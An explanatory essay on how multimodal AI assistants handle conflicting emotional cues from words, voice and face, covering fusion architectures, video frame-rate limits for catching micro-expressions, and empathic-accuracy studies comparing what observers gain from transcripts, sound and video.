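# When face, voice and words disagree: which emotional signal a multimodal AI system should trust

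## What it means for words, voice and face to disagree

Emotion recognition is the inference of a person's emotional state from outward evidence, usually their words, voice and facial movements. Multimodal emotion recognition combines several of these signals. The signals usually agree, as when an angry person uses angry words in a loud voice while frowning. When they point to different emotions at the same moment, researchers call this emotional conflict or incongruence, and a multimodal system needs some way of dealing with it.

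Suppose a user is working through a long form with a voice-and-video assistant, which asks how it is going. The user answers, "I'm fine, let's carry on," in a flat voice, and for a moment their face looks strained. Someone reading only the transcript would see no reason not to move on to the next box. The recording gives some reason to hesitate, though it is hard to say how much.

Companies already sell assistants that could meet this situation. Nuance Labs' *Meet Emma, the First Nuplex Persona* (2026) presents an AI persona for face-to-face conversation, built on a model that handles sound and video in both directions at once. Roy and Ranjan point out in *Why 'I'm Fine' Doesn't Always Mean Fine* that "I'm fine" can mean contentment, suppressed distress or sarcastic resignation, depending on how the speaker delivers it. A OnePoll survey of 2,000 British adults for the Mental Health Foundation,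 a charity, found that people said "I'm fine" 14 times a week on average, and that only 19% really meant it. These figures are rough, because respondents were describing their own habits and the charity wanted the data for a campaign. People who don't mean it aren't necessarily in distress either, since "I'm fine" is often just a customary reply.

### Three channels, two of them in the speech

A channel, or modality, is one stream of evidence about a person. The assistant has three: the words, the voice and the face. Voice here means prosody, which is the pitch, loudness, rhythm and timbre of the speech. A recording of a spoken sentence contains both words and prosody, but a transcript keeps only the words.

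How much goes missing with it? Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?*, put a number on the loss. They took labelled sentences (sarcastic or not, for instance) and trained one model to predict the label from the transcript and another to predict it from the sound. Then they measured how far each channel reduced the uncertainty about the label. In symbols, the information that a channel X carries about a label Y is

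MI(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand, in bits, and H(Y | X) is what remains once the channel is known. For sarcasm and for emotion the sound carried more than ten times as much information as the transcript. For whether a sentence was a question it carried only 2.4 times as much, since English word order already marks most questions. Their example of a sentence that needs its prosody is "I really love this place!", which could be sincere or the opposite.

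The tenfold ratio comes from models that saw single sentences without the surrounding conversation, and the sarcasm came from television comedies, where actors deliver it for an audience. The gap is probably smaller in practice, because an assistant that remembers the last ten minutes of conversation has more evidence than one line of transcript provides.

Conflict between channels is also a matter of degree. Jing and Laban (2026), in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, place the words and the voice of an utterance as two points in a space with three axes: valence (how positive or negative the emotion is), arousal (how excited) and dominance (how much in control). They position the words by averaging dictionary ratings for each word, and the voice with a trained model. The method assigns a higher probability of conflict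 the further apart the two points are. The scores match human judgments of mismatch fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.65, but averaging over single words misses negation, so "I'm not fine" scores much like "I'm fine". The user with the form would probably land somewhere in the middle on this kind of measure, with mildly positive words and a voice close to neutral. Jing and Laban add that human listeners also find it hard to judge whether words and voice conflict.

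### Why channels disagree

In *Beyond Multimodal Emotion Conflict*, a research proposal, Wang and Zhou (2026) argue that a discrepancy between words, voice and face does not by itself establish that someone is hiding something. Mixed feelings, personal style and context can also cause one. The right response depends on the cause, and the user's same sentence, voice and strained look could have different causes.

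A user who had bad news an hour ago and wants to finish the form before thinking about it is concealing a feeling. *Nonverbal Leakage and Clues to Deception* (Ekman and Friesen, 1969) observes that hiding a feeling usually takes more than suppressing it. A depressed patient who wants to leave hospital, for example, has to look optimistic as well as not look sad. Ekman and Friesen use "leakage" for hidden information that escapes despite these efforts, typically through parts of the body that a person monitors less closely than words. A micro-expression is a facial movement lasting a fraction of a second (1/25 of a second, according to the Paul Ekman Group's *Micro Expressions*) that is said to leak a hidden emotion, though Matsumoto and Wilson (2023) warn that such movements are infrequent and easy to misread.

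Ekman and Friesen also distinguished leakage from what they called a deception clue, which shows that someone is concealing something but not what. The user's strained look is at best a deception clue, so an assistant that saw it would know nothing about the bad news. The user's choice to hide the news also deserves some respect, so the assistant should probably carry on, and perhaps mention that the form can wait until tomorrow.

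Suppose instead that the user has had no bad news and is simply tired, and says "I'm fine" because that is how people answer the question. Ekman and Friesen called such conventions display rules, the habits of a culture, role or family that govern when people tone a feeling down or cover it with another. The campaign group Time to Change surveyed over 2,000 people in Britain about why they say they are okay when they are not. According to Mental Health Today, the most common reasons were that people who ask how you are don't necessarily want the honest answer (54%) and that respondents did not want to burden anyone (52%). The campaign advised people to "Ask Twice". That makes sense when someone says "I'm fine" out of politeness, because they are holding back only on the assumption that the question was a formality, and a second question removes that assumption. But a second question can feel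 like prying to someone who is working hard to keep composed.

A sarcastic speaker, unlike one concealing a feeling, wants the listener to notice the mismatch. If a form has just crashed for the third time and the user says "I'm fine, let's carry on" in a flat voice, that is a complaint. An assistant that took the words literally would seem obtuse, and one that offered sympathy for some hidden sadness would seem worse. The assistant should acknowledge the crash and fix it.

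When someone has mixed feelings, their words and face can disagree and both be accurate. A user filling in an application to move a parent into a care home may both want it finished and dread finishing it. *Conflict-Aware Multimodal Fusion for Ambivalence and Hesitancy Recognition* (Bekhouche, Telli and colleagues, 2026) defines ambivalence as holding conflicting feelings about the same thing at the same time, and gives the example of a patient who agrees to a treatment plan aloud while the face shows doubt. The study used 1,427 short interview videos from 300 people in Canada, in which experts had marked the moments of ambivalence or hesitancy. A mismatch between face and language accounted for 42.6% of the annotated conflict segments, and one between language and body for another 26.6%. *BAH Dataset for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition in Videos for Digital Behavioural Change* (2025),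 which introduced the collection, notes that conflict can also occur within a single channel, as when an expression wavers. A system that trusted only one channel would miss one of the care-home applicant's feelings. A better reply would leave room for both, for instance by offering to go through the next part of the form slowly.

The strain may also have nothing to do with the form. The user may have a bad back, or a neighbour may have started drilling. In either case, the user meant exactly what they said, and the assistant should go on with the form. A face is evidence about a person's whole situation, and the assistant sees only a small part of it. *Benchmarking and Bridging Emotion Conflicts for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a test set of conflicting clips from films and television. In one, a character looks worried during a conversation about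 a family meal of dumplings, and the written explanation attached to the clip suggests that the worry might come from personal issues unrelated to the conversation.

Finally, there may be no conflict in the person at all, only an error in the system's reading. Every channel is open to this:

- A frown of concentration can pass for anger. Hong, Kulić and Tian (2026), in *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused*, compared an older system, a face-only emotion classifier combined with an object detector, with human descriptions of people working alongside a robot. Its output came out more negative in tone than the humans' descriptions, which used words like "focused" and "content". Part of that gap may come from its terse labels, since "neutral" scores zero where a sentence about a calm, engaged worker scores positive.
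- Some faces look angry at rest. In *Structural resemblance to emotional expressions predicts evaluation of emotionally neutral faces*, the researchers ran neutral faces through a classifier trained on emotional expressions, and the faces that people had rated as threatening were the ones that resembled anger.
- Dialect misleads systems that read only words. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), a popular text-based model wrongly detected anger in 25% of tweets in General American English and in 60% of tweets in African American Vernacular English. Those were written posts, but it would be surprising if accents did no comparable damage to the reading of voices.
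- Recording conditions matter as well. According to *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025), models rated the intensity of emotion fairly reliably in clean studio clips and poorly in recordings of parliamentary speeches, where background noise and movement are a suspected cause. *Face Is Not All You Need* (2026) tested seven models on clips with impaired channels. The best of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash, reached an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of 46.61 out of 100.

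If the strained look was a shadow from a desk lamp, then "You seem upset" is false, and the user has to correct it. The remedy is to get a better image or give less weight to the one available.

Agreement among words, voice and face doesn't show that a user is sincere, either. Wang and Zhou note that concealment may not always produce an obvious conflict in every channel. If a user says "I'm fine" in a bright voice with a convincing smile, the assistant has no conflict to detect, whatever the user feels.

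### Felt and perceived emotion

A user's emotion can mean at least two things. Felt emotion is what the person experiences, and only that person can report it. Perceived emotion is what observers judge the person to feel. *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (2026), a study of social media posts, adds a third between them, the emotion a person expresses. It also explains that research relies on observers because their labels are easy to collect in bulk by crowdsourcing.

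Speakers' ratings of their own emotions can differ greatly from listeners' ratings. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) compared the two for recorded monologues whose speakers had rated themselves straight after speaking. On a scale from 1 (perfect agreement) through 0 (none) to −1 (perfect disagreement), agreement was about 0.30 for valence. For activation, meaning how calm or excited the speaker was, it was −0.04, effectively none. Agreement was much higher in a second collection, of acted conversations (0.78 for valence and 0.56 for activation), probably partly because those speakers rated themselves after watching their own recordings, which made them observers too.

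A model trained on observers' labels reproduces the gap between observers' ratings and speakers' own. El-Tawil and colleagues trained a voice model on listeners' ratings of podcast speech. On the monologues, its agreement on activation was 0.48 with listeners and 0.03 with the speakers themselves. Its agreement with speakers on valence was higher, and rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 where a language model estimated that the content mattered personally to the speaker. This is encouraging for speech about something like a divorce, but less helpful for "I'm fine, let's carry on", which has hardly any content to go on.

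Hong and colleagues found a similar drop with a robot. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model that takes in video, described the emotions of people in a handover task, and its descriptions had a similarity of 0.860 to those of human onlookers. In a second experiment, a delivery robot deliberately failed by stopping too far away, and the 40 participants wrote down what they were feeling. The model's descriptions had a similarity of 0.693 to these reports. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the tasks differed and people wrote their reports after the event, but the researchers think the drop more likely occurred because the model has only the information an onlooker has. When the robot adapted its apology to the emotion the model had inferred, 31 of the 40 participants preferred that to a fixed apology, though one found the repeated apology "very disrespectful".

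Whether a system should predict perceived or felt emotion depends on its job. A program that coaches people for job interviews should predict perceived emotion, because the user wants to know how an interviewer will take a flat voice. A mental-health service needs felt emotion, because a model that reproduces onlookers' opinions may fail people who are good at seeming well. Benchmarks often blur this distinction. Han and colleagues refer to a clip's "true emotion" in their test set, but the clips show actors. Each label comes from a majority vote among AI-generated readings of the sound, the picture and the two combined, which three people then checked. The labels are a careful record of perceived emotion, but they don't measure felt emotion.

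### Five positions, three questions

There are five main views of what the assistant should do with the user's flat "I'm fine":

- Trust the words: people are the best authority on their own state, so the assistant should take the user to be fine and carry on.
- Trust the face and voice: people control them less well than their words, so the assistant should take the user to be under strain.
- Weigh each channel by its reliability: a clear recording of the voice should count for more than a glimpse of a badly lit face, and the overall reading should follow from the weights.
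- Keep the conflict open and ask: the mismatch is itself information, so the assistant should leave it unresolved and put a short question to the user.
- Refrain from inferring feelings from faces and voices: the assistant should respond to what the user says and make no guess about emotion from the rest, however clear the recording.

These positions differ partly over values, especially privacy, but much of the disagreement depends on three questions of fact. The first is whether a contradicting face or voice shows what a person feels. Trusting the face and voice makes sense only if it does so often enough, and the case for refraining is strongest if it does not. The second is which channel current models follow when channels conflict. Han and colleagues found that the models they tested relied on the sound and neglected the picture, and a model with a fixed bias like this will not weigh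 the evidence even when instructed to. The third is whether such a bias can be corrected. This matters most for weighing the channels, which requires a model that can stop following the channel it usually relies on when that channel is poor.

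## How one language model takes in text, sound and video

An assistant can weigh a strained face only if information about it reaches the part of the system that writes the reply, and in some designs it never does. Engineers build assistants like the one in the form example in three main ways. A cascade turns the user's speech into a transcript and passes only that to a language model. Late fusion runs a separate classifier on each channel and merges the results. An omni-modal model takes text, sound and images or video into one network as a single sequence.

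### The cascade

A cascade is a chain of three programs. A speech recogniser transcribes what the user said, a language model writes a reply to the transcript, and a speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud. In the example, the language model receives only the words "I'm fine, let's carry on". The transcript leaves out the flat tone of voice, and none of the three programs receives the camera picture. The assistant will move on to the next box, just as it would for a user who said the same words cheerfully.

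So a cascade relies on the words because of how it is built. A developer could reduce this reliance by adding a program that writes notes such as "flat tone" into the transcript. The language model would then have a hint about the voice, but no recording to check it against.

Speech-to-speech models take in audio directly instead of a transcript. OpenAI's developer guide *Realtime conversations* lists two benefits, shorter delays and "more data to work with around the tone and inflection" of the user's voice. A model that can take in sound can still answer without using it. Google documents an "agentic" mode for analysing video in which recent Gemini models load only the transcript, frames or sound they need for the question. If a model answers from the transcript alone, it has only the words, as in a cascade.

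### Late fusion

Late fusion keeps all three channels but summarises each one before combining them. A classifier for the words, another for the voice and another for the face each give a probability to every emotion e, and the system takes a weighted average:

P(e) = w₁ · P_words(e) + w₂ · P_voice(e) + w₃ · P_face(e),

where the weights add up to 1. For the user with the form, the outputs might look like this (the numbers are invented):

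| Classifier | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Voice | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Face | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Average with equal weights | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The system reports a neutral user, with low confidence. It would produce the same report if the recording had given the three classifiers no useful evidence and each had output probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The average therefore can't distinguish a user whose channels conflict from one for whom there is hardly any evidence. A designer should keep the separate outputs and compare them, which makes a simple conflict detector. But three short lists of probabilities leave out most of what might explain the conflict, such as a drill that started next door just before the user looked strained.

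Designers can also merge the channels earlier, before classifying any of them. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) do this for words and voice in *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict*. They take the words from the speech recogniser Whisper and the sound of the voice from a program built for generating speech. From each, they keep the stretches with the largest internal values, on the theory that emotional moments stand out. A small network then learns how much weight to give each stretch and outputs probabilities for seven emotions. I'm not sure the theory suits the user's flat voice, where the evidence is a lack of emphasis, though large values inside a network needn't mean loud speech.

 

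### One sequence of tokens

An omni-modal model has no separate emotion classifiers. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes one such model, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, in some detail. Alibaba Cloud's developer guide, *Qwen-Omni*, still recommends that model for applications that need spoken replies. The user's answer, which lasts about two seconds, would pass through the model in five steps.

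The first step is encoding, in which parts of the model called encoders turn sound and images into lists of numbers. The microphone signal arrives as 16,000 measurements a second, which the system converts into a spectrogram, a table of the energy in 128 frequency bands with a new column every 10 milliseconds. The audio encoder compresses every sixteen columns into one list of numbers covering about 160 milliseconds, so the user's two seconds become 12 or 13 lists. The word "fine" might take up two or three. Those few lists must represent both the word and the way the user said it, because the model has no separate input for prosody. A vision encoder cuts each video frame into small patches and turns those into lists of numbers too.

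A language model represents each piece of a word as a long list of numbers, and pieces with related meanings have similar lists. The encoders' lists differ in length and arrangement, so a small network called a projector translates them next. In its simplest form, the projector computes z = Wx + b, where x is the encoder's list, z is the list that the language model receives, and training sets the numbers in W and b. For example, in *OmniScript* (2026), a project on writing scripts from films, the developers froze the language model and trained only the projectors, so sounds and pictures had to fit the representations it had already learned from text. Mukherjee, Negi and colleagues (2026) point out in *C3PO* that the sound and image parts of such models are usually much smaller than the language model.

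The system then puts everything into one sequence of tokens. A token is one unit of input, such as a piece of a word, a slice of sound or a patch of an image. The sequence here would start with the developer's instructions and the conversation so far, followed by patches from the first frame, slices of sound, patches from the next frame, and so on.

Attention connects the tokens. From each token the model computes a query, a key and a value, which are again lists of numbers. To work out how much an earlier token j should influence token i, it multiplies i's query by j's key and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

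weight(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d),

where d is the length of the lists and the sum runs over all the tokens that i can draw on. Token i then takes in the values of the other tokens in proportion to these weights. Suppose the scaled scores are 2 for the sound of "fine", 1 for a patch that shows the user's brow and 0 for a patch of wall. The weights come out at about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A real model repeats this many times in parallel and over dozens of layers, with different queries and keys each time.

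Finally, the model generates its answer. It turns the numbers at the end of the sequence into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. It never has to produce a label such as "sad". The strained brow may make "Sure, and we can stop whenever you like" a little more probable than "Sure, what's your postcode?", or it may affect only the sound of the reply. Google Cloud's *Gemini Live API overview* lists a feature called affective dialog, which adapts the style and tone of the response to the user's expression. An assistant could use it to answer a flat voice gently while still taking the words at face value.

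### Lining up the channels

The channels produce tokens at very different rates. According to Google's documentation, Gemini samples recorded video at one frame a second and uses 66 or 258 tokens per frame, depending on the resolution, plus 32 tokens for each second of sound. The user's two seconds would take 132 or 516 picture tokens and 64 sound tokens, while a transcript of the same sentence needs about eight. Qwen3.5-Omni compresses sound further. Its 256,000-token limit fits more than ten hours of audio, or 400 seconds of high-definition video at one frame a second. These counts don't determine how much influence a channel has, because attention can give one token more weight than hundreds of others.

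The model also needs to know which sound goes with which picture. If the strain appears as the user says "fine", it may bear on the answer, and if it appears a second later it may be about the drill. Developers deal with this by giving every token a position in time, which changes the attention score between two tokens according to how far apart they are. Three generations of Qwen models show how unsettled the method is:

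- *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) used time steps of 40 milliseconds and cut the recording into two-second chunks, with the pictures of each chunk placed before its sound.
- *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) dropped the fixed chunks and relied on time positions alone, at 80 milliseconds a step.
- *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* describes steps of 160 milliseconds and adds timestamps in ordinary text. The team had found that time positions alone became too sparse for the frames of long videos.

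*When Does Sharing Work?* (2026) gives a more favorable view of pure time positions, and reports that a model trained mostly on clips of 5 to 30 seconds could handle videos several times longer. For the user with the form, the clips are short, so the frame rate is a harder limit than the length. If frames arrive a second apart, the model can't time the strained look more precisely than that, however finely it divides the sound.

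The mismatch in time resolution also affects emotion recognition, where *Multimodal Self-Attention Network with Temporal Alignment for Audio-Visual Emotion Recognition* (2026) calls it "fundamental yet underexplored". If a system takes in 25 sound tokens and 5 video frames a second and simply numbers the tokens of each stream, sound token 10 falls at 0.4 seconds and frame 10 at 2 seconds, yet attention treats them as simultaneous. Multiplying the frame numbers by 25/5 corrects this, because frame 10 then gets position 50, the same position as the sound at 2 seconds.

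*Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) observes that a common clock makes the positions of frames and sound comparable but does not let the two interact. In most omni-modal models, they first interact inside the language model, after each encoder has compressed its own stream. The video encoder in these models compresses the face without access to the voice, so it may lose facial details that matter only in combination with the voice.

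### Encoders built for other jobs

When an audio encoder compresses sound, it keeps what its training rewards. Alibaba trained the Qwen3.5-Omni audio encoder on 40 million hours of sound paired with text from a speech recogniser. A cheerful "I'm fine" and a flat one have the same transcript, so this stage of training does little to make the encoder preserve the difference. Peng and colleagues argue that encoders of this kind put meaning ahead of prosody, which leaves the language model without the cues it needs when tone and words conflict. Some prosody probably still gets through, because stress and pauses help with transcription and because Alibaba later trained the whole model on more than 100 million hours of audio-visual material.

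Qwen3.5-Omni uses a SigLIP 2 vision encoder, which learned mainly by matching pictures with captions. A caption for the user's video frame would probably be something like "a person sitting at a desk", with no mention of a tightened brow. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DEFT-LLM*, name two further obstacles to recognizing micro-expressions. Models mix up what a face looks like at rest with how it is moving, and the emotion labels in the available collections don't fully match the muscle movements.

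In *MEGC2026*, a competition on micro-expressions, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) asked two small vision-language models, Qwen2.5VL-3B and Qwen3VL-4B, to sort clips into positive, negative and surprise. Both had an average recall of 0.333, the same as a program that gives the same answer every time. After extra training on micro-expression questions, one model rose to 0.422 and the other stayed at 0.333. The wording of their answers moved much closer to the experts' wording, so they had learned to write about micro-expressions better than to recognise them. The test had only 24 clips, and larger models may do better.

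More emotional data would help, but there isn't much of it. Peng and colleagues pooled six public collections and got 66 hours of training material. For conflict between tone and words, they mention a sarcasm collection of 690 sitcom clips, and they built a new test set of 378 clips, about 19 minutes long. A language model wrote the scenarios, a speech synthesiser voiced them, and twelve people removed any clip whose tone was weak or ambiguous, which might well have excluded mild flatness like the user's. Recordings with both sound and pictures are a minority even in general training data. They made up 15% of the data for *OmniVinci* (2025), another omni-modal model.

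### What one frame a second can catch

Micro-expressions raise a simpler problem, which is whether the model receives them at all. Video at f frames per second has a frame every 1/f seconds. An expression that lasts d seconds falls on a frame if it begins no more than d seconds before one. If it begins at a random moment, the chance of that is d divided by 1/f, and a probability can't exceed 1, so

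P(at least one frame) = min(1, d × f).

If a model samples video at 2 frames a second, an expression lasting 0.2 seconds has a 40% chance of appearing in a sampled frame. At 1 frame a second, an expression lasting 0.04 seconds (1/25 of a second, the Paul Ekman Group's figure for micro-expressions) has a 4% chance. Fan and colleagues put the upper limit for a micro-expression at about half a second.

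| Length of expression | 1 frame a second | 2 frames a second | 25 frames a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 seconds | 0.04 | 0.08 | 1 |
| 0.2 seconds | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 second | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Current products fall mostly in the left-hand columns. Gemini models take one frame a second from recorded video unless developers set another rate, and Google warns that the default may lose detail in fast action. For live conversation, Google Cloud's *Send audio and video streams* also specifies one frame a second. Alibaba says Qwen3.5-Omni's frame rate varies with the video, but gives its limit for high-definition video at one frame a second. A live Gemini assistant would therefore miss a strained look lasting 0.2 seconds four times out of five.

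The calculation is different for OpenAI's voice models because they accept single images. OpenAI's model page for gpt-realtime lists video as not supported. webrtcHacks, a site for developers of video-call software, switched video on anyway and found that the system took a snapshot whenever the user asked the model to look at something. The user with the form hasn't asked for that, so the model would receive no picture of their face. If an application took one snapshot at a random moment during the two-second answer, the probability of catching a 0.2-second expression would be 0.2/2, or 0.1. Developers can also imitate video, as in an example from Pydantic, which makes programming tools. It sends one camera frame a second alongside the microphone sound, so the left-hand column of the table applies again.

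A system that samples one frame a second is more likely to catch a brief expression if it recurs. If the user's face tightened briefly five times, the chance of catching it at least once would be 1 − 0.8⁵, about 0.67. But a single frame doesn't show how long an expression lasted. Fan and colleagues call short duration the telltale sign of a micro-expression, and in one frame a brief look of strain looks the same as a frown that has lasted all afternoon. To tell them apart, a system needs several frames in quick succession.

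At 25 frames a second and Gemini's lowest resolution, ten minutes of conversation would take 990,000 tokens for the pictures alone, nearly all of a one-million-token limit. *OmniEncoder* (Bai, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes an encoder that needs fewer tokens. It processes sound and video together at 25 frames a second, but passes on full pictures only twice a second, along with one small token per frame that carries the movement. On a test of recognising dives it scored 90.8%, against 25.7% for a version of Qwen2.5-Omni that the team had trained on the same task with its usual sparse frames. On a sign-language test the figures were 97.8% and 37.3%. The encoder started from one that another team had trained on video, which may explain part of the gain, and Bai and colleagues didn't test facial expressions. Still, their results make it likely that developers use sparse frames to save computation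 and could change this.

Leaked micro-expressions are therefore a poor reason to trust the face at today's default settings. Expressions that last a second or more don't have this problem, and neither does the voice, because the systems take in sound without gaps.

### Why a shared space doesn't settle whom to believe

One advantage of putting the channels into one sequence is that attention can relate the strained look to the word "fine" and to the form that crashed three minutes earlier. The model receives the conflicting signals, whereas late fusion would average them. Combining channels also helps when each supplies something the other lacks. Bai and colleagues' system got 10.2% of words wrong when it transcribed speech from sound alone, and 7.2% when it also had the speaker's face.

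But the attention weights come from training, and ordinary training material seldom shows which channel to follow. Ma and Lin (2026), in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, explain that in most clips the sound and the picture support the same answer. A model asked which instrument is playing can identify a cello from the picture without using the sound and still get the full reward. Only a mismatched clip, such as one with a cello on screen and a trumpet on the soundtrack, would expose this shortcut, and such clips are rare in natural data. When Ma and Lin made some by swapping soundtracks, the picture affected answers about sound roughly as much as the sound did. Emotional recordings allow the same shortcut, because people who sound angry usually look angry too.

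A model's preference for one channel can also form after the channels share one representation space. Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text-Dominance*, found that this preference emerges in the middle and later layers of the network.

Ma and Lin's questions, such as "Is there a cello sound?", at least make clear which channel should decide the answer. "How is the user feeling?" doesn't, so a model has to learn which channel to trust from its training labels. In Peng and colleagues' test set, someone says "Happy birthday to you, this is a gift for you" in a perfunctory tone to a person they dislike, and the correct answer is "neutral", because the label follows the voice. A model trained on many such examples would learn to trust the voice over the words. It would read the birthday greeting correctly but misread a user who really is fine and has a sore throat.

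## The case for trusting the words

A cascade relies on the words because it receives nothing else, and some models that receive all three channels also favor the words by default. People who defend trusting the words think an assistant should start from them even when it also has a clear recording of the face and voice. They argue partly from what words can express and who gets to describe a feeling, and partly from experiments in which observers guessed what a filmed person was thinking or feeling and researchers compared the guesses with the person's own account.

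### What a sentence can express

Patterson, Fridlund and Crivelli (2023), in *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication*, object to the term "body language" because faces and gestures lack features that make real languages precise. For example, a sentence such as "it is sunny outside" can be true or false, and anyone can check it by looking. A smile from someone standing close is not true or false in that way. It might mean the person likes you if you are on a date, but probably not if you are in a boxing ring or on a used-car lot.

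Words also generally have more stable meanings than facial expressions. Patterson and colleagues imagine asking a friend about the weather and getting a scowl. The scowl may mean that the weather is bad, that the question was silly because the weather is obviously bad, that the friend has more important things to think about, or that the friend is still angry about yesterday's argument. Posture and gaze might or might not help you choose between these readings.

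The user's strained look is at least as ambiguous, since it could come from the form, the bad news, a sore back or the neighbour's drill. If the user said "My back hurts, but let's carry on", they would be stating the feeling, its cause and what they want to do about it. Patterson and colleagues add that people give off nonverbal signals all the time, even when they pass a stranger in silence and don't want to interact. The strained look may therefore not have been part of the user's reply, whereas an answer in words is at least meant for whoever asked the question.

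This argument shows that words can be precise, but not that they always are. People say "I'm fine" so routinely that it often tells the listener very little, and even a precise statement can be false. Still, a vague sentence is easier to clarify than a vague expression, because the speaker can add another sentence, while a longer look at the face may reveal only the same scowl.

### Who has authority over a feeling

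People's statements about their own minds carry special weight, which philosophers call first-person authority. If an adult says "I'm bored", listeners don't normally ask for evidence, though they might if the same person said a colleague was bored.

One reason to defer to users' words is that people have better evidence about their own feelings than an assistant does. The user knows about the bad news or the sore back, while the assistant has two seconds of sound and perhaps a few pictures. But people can misjudge their own feelings, as when someone sincerely shouts that they aren't angry. If better evidence were the only reason to defer, a system with good enough sensors could in principle overrule the user.

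The other reason to trust the words is respect, which applies even when the words are inaccurate. Suppose a dinner guest says "No thanks, I've had enough" and the host refills the plate anyway. Even if the guest is still hungry, the host has been rude, because the decision was the guest's. Competent adults can likewise decide which of their feelings to bring into a conversation. An assistant that answers "You seem upset" replaces the user's account with its own, and the user then has to argue with a machine about how they feel.

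The user's sentence also combines a report, "I'm fine", with a request, "Let's carry on". A request can't be false, so an assistant can act on it without believing the report, which could be mistaken or merely polite. The argument from respect therefore still applies in many cases where people don't mean "I'm fine".

This argument has limits. Authority belongs to the speaker, and the transcript is only part of what the speaker said, as the sarcastic user shows. The argument is also weaker when the person isn't competent to decide or when a mistake could be dangerous. And because it is about how to treat people, it can't establish whether their words are accurate.

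### How the experiments work

Psychologists call the ability to infer what someone is thinking or feeling at a given moment empathic accuracy. William Ickes and colleagues introduced the usual way of measuring it in 1990. In the version that researchers use to test many observers on the same material, it has four steps:

1. Researchers film someone in a conversation or an interview.
2. The speaker watches the recording, stops it wherever they remember having had a thought or feeling, and writes it down.
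3. Observers watch the same recording, which stops at the same moments, and write down what they think was in the speaker's mind.
4. Coders compare each guess with the speaker's own note and give points for similarity.

Hall and Schmid Mast (2007), in *Sources of Accuracy in the Empathic Accuracy Paradigm*, illustrate the scoring with a speaker who had written "BORED!" An observer who thought the speaker was "kind of interested" got no points, one who wrote "calm, just listening; no emotion" got one, and one who mentioned the speaker feeling bored and uncomfortable got the full two.

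Gesn and Ickes used the method in 1999 to find out which channels observers need. Some observers received the full video, some received only the sound, and others saw the picture with the speech electronically filtered so that they could hear the tone of voice but not make out the words. Observers who could hear the words did about equally well with and without the picture, and far better than those who couldn't. Hall and Schmid Mast point out that filtering distorts the voice and is frustrating to listen to, which may partly explain why the observers who heard filtered speech did badly.

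### Words, voice and picture compared

Hall and Schmid Mast therefore left the speech unfiltered and added a transcript. They filmed pairs of students debating which films of the past ten years had been the most influential, with $2 for whoever got more of their own choices onto a final list. From six speakers they selected 16 moments, eight clearly thoughts ("Why am I doing this?") and eight clearly feelings ("beaten"). Another 197 students were each given one of four versions of the recordings. Some were asked to infer both thoughts and feelings, and others only thoughts or only feelings.

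| What observers received | Asked for thoughts and feelings: score on all 16 moments (out of 32) | Asked for feelings: score on the eight feelings (out of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Full video with sound | 9.06 | 5.20 |
| Sound only | 8.86 | 4.56 |
| Transcript only | 6.12 | 3.38 |
| Silent video | 4.15 | 2.94 |

All the scores are low, though higher than the 1.89 out of 32 that the researchers got by shuffling observers' answers among the questions. In the first column, adding the picture to the sound made almost no difference. Observers with a transcript did better than those with silent video, but the gap could have been chance and was even smaller for feelings. Observers who heard the speech did clearly better than those who read it. The experiment therefore supports listening to people more strongly than reading a transcript of what they said.

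Hodges and Kezer (2021) note in *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words* that reading a transcript is harder than watching or listening, which may explain part of the transcript's disadvantage. A language model doesn't have that difficulty. In *Reading between the lines*, Oded, Rubin and colleagues found that GPT-4, Claude and Gemini matched or exceeded human empathic accuracy from text alone. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4 with much stronger models, so current models can probably infer more from a transcript than this result shows.

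Zaki, Bolger and Ochsner (2009), in *Unpacking the Informational Bases of Empathic Accuracy*, raise a different worry. The scoring may favour verbal evidence if observers write down their guesses and coders compare them with written notes. Zaki and colleagues replaced the writing with a slider that ran from 1 (very negative) to 9 (very positive). Speakers told emotional stories from their own lives, watched the recordings within half an hour, and moved the slider to show how they had felt from moment to moment. Observers then used the same kind of slider to rate how they thought the speaker had felt.

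The score was the correlation between the two sets of ratings, averaged over five-second periods. It would be 1 if the observer's ratings rose and fell exactly with the speaker's, and 0 if they were unrelated. Using correlation also avoids a flaw in some early measures of empathy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Empathy* explains that on those measures, two people who both ticked the middle of every scale would seem to understand each other perfectly. An observer who left Zaki's slider in the middle would get no credit.

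The study had 93 observers and 40 clips from 11 speakers. The average correlation was 0.47 for observers with sound and picture, 0.31 for those with sound alone and 0.21 for those with silent video. Observers therefore tracked roughly 22%, 10% and 4% of the variation in the speakers' feelings (the squared correlations). So the advantage of sound over picture didn't depend on written scoring. The picture added a good deal here, unlike in Hall and Schmid Mast's experiment, but some of that gain could reflect differences between the groups, because the observers with both channels came from an earlier study.

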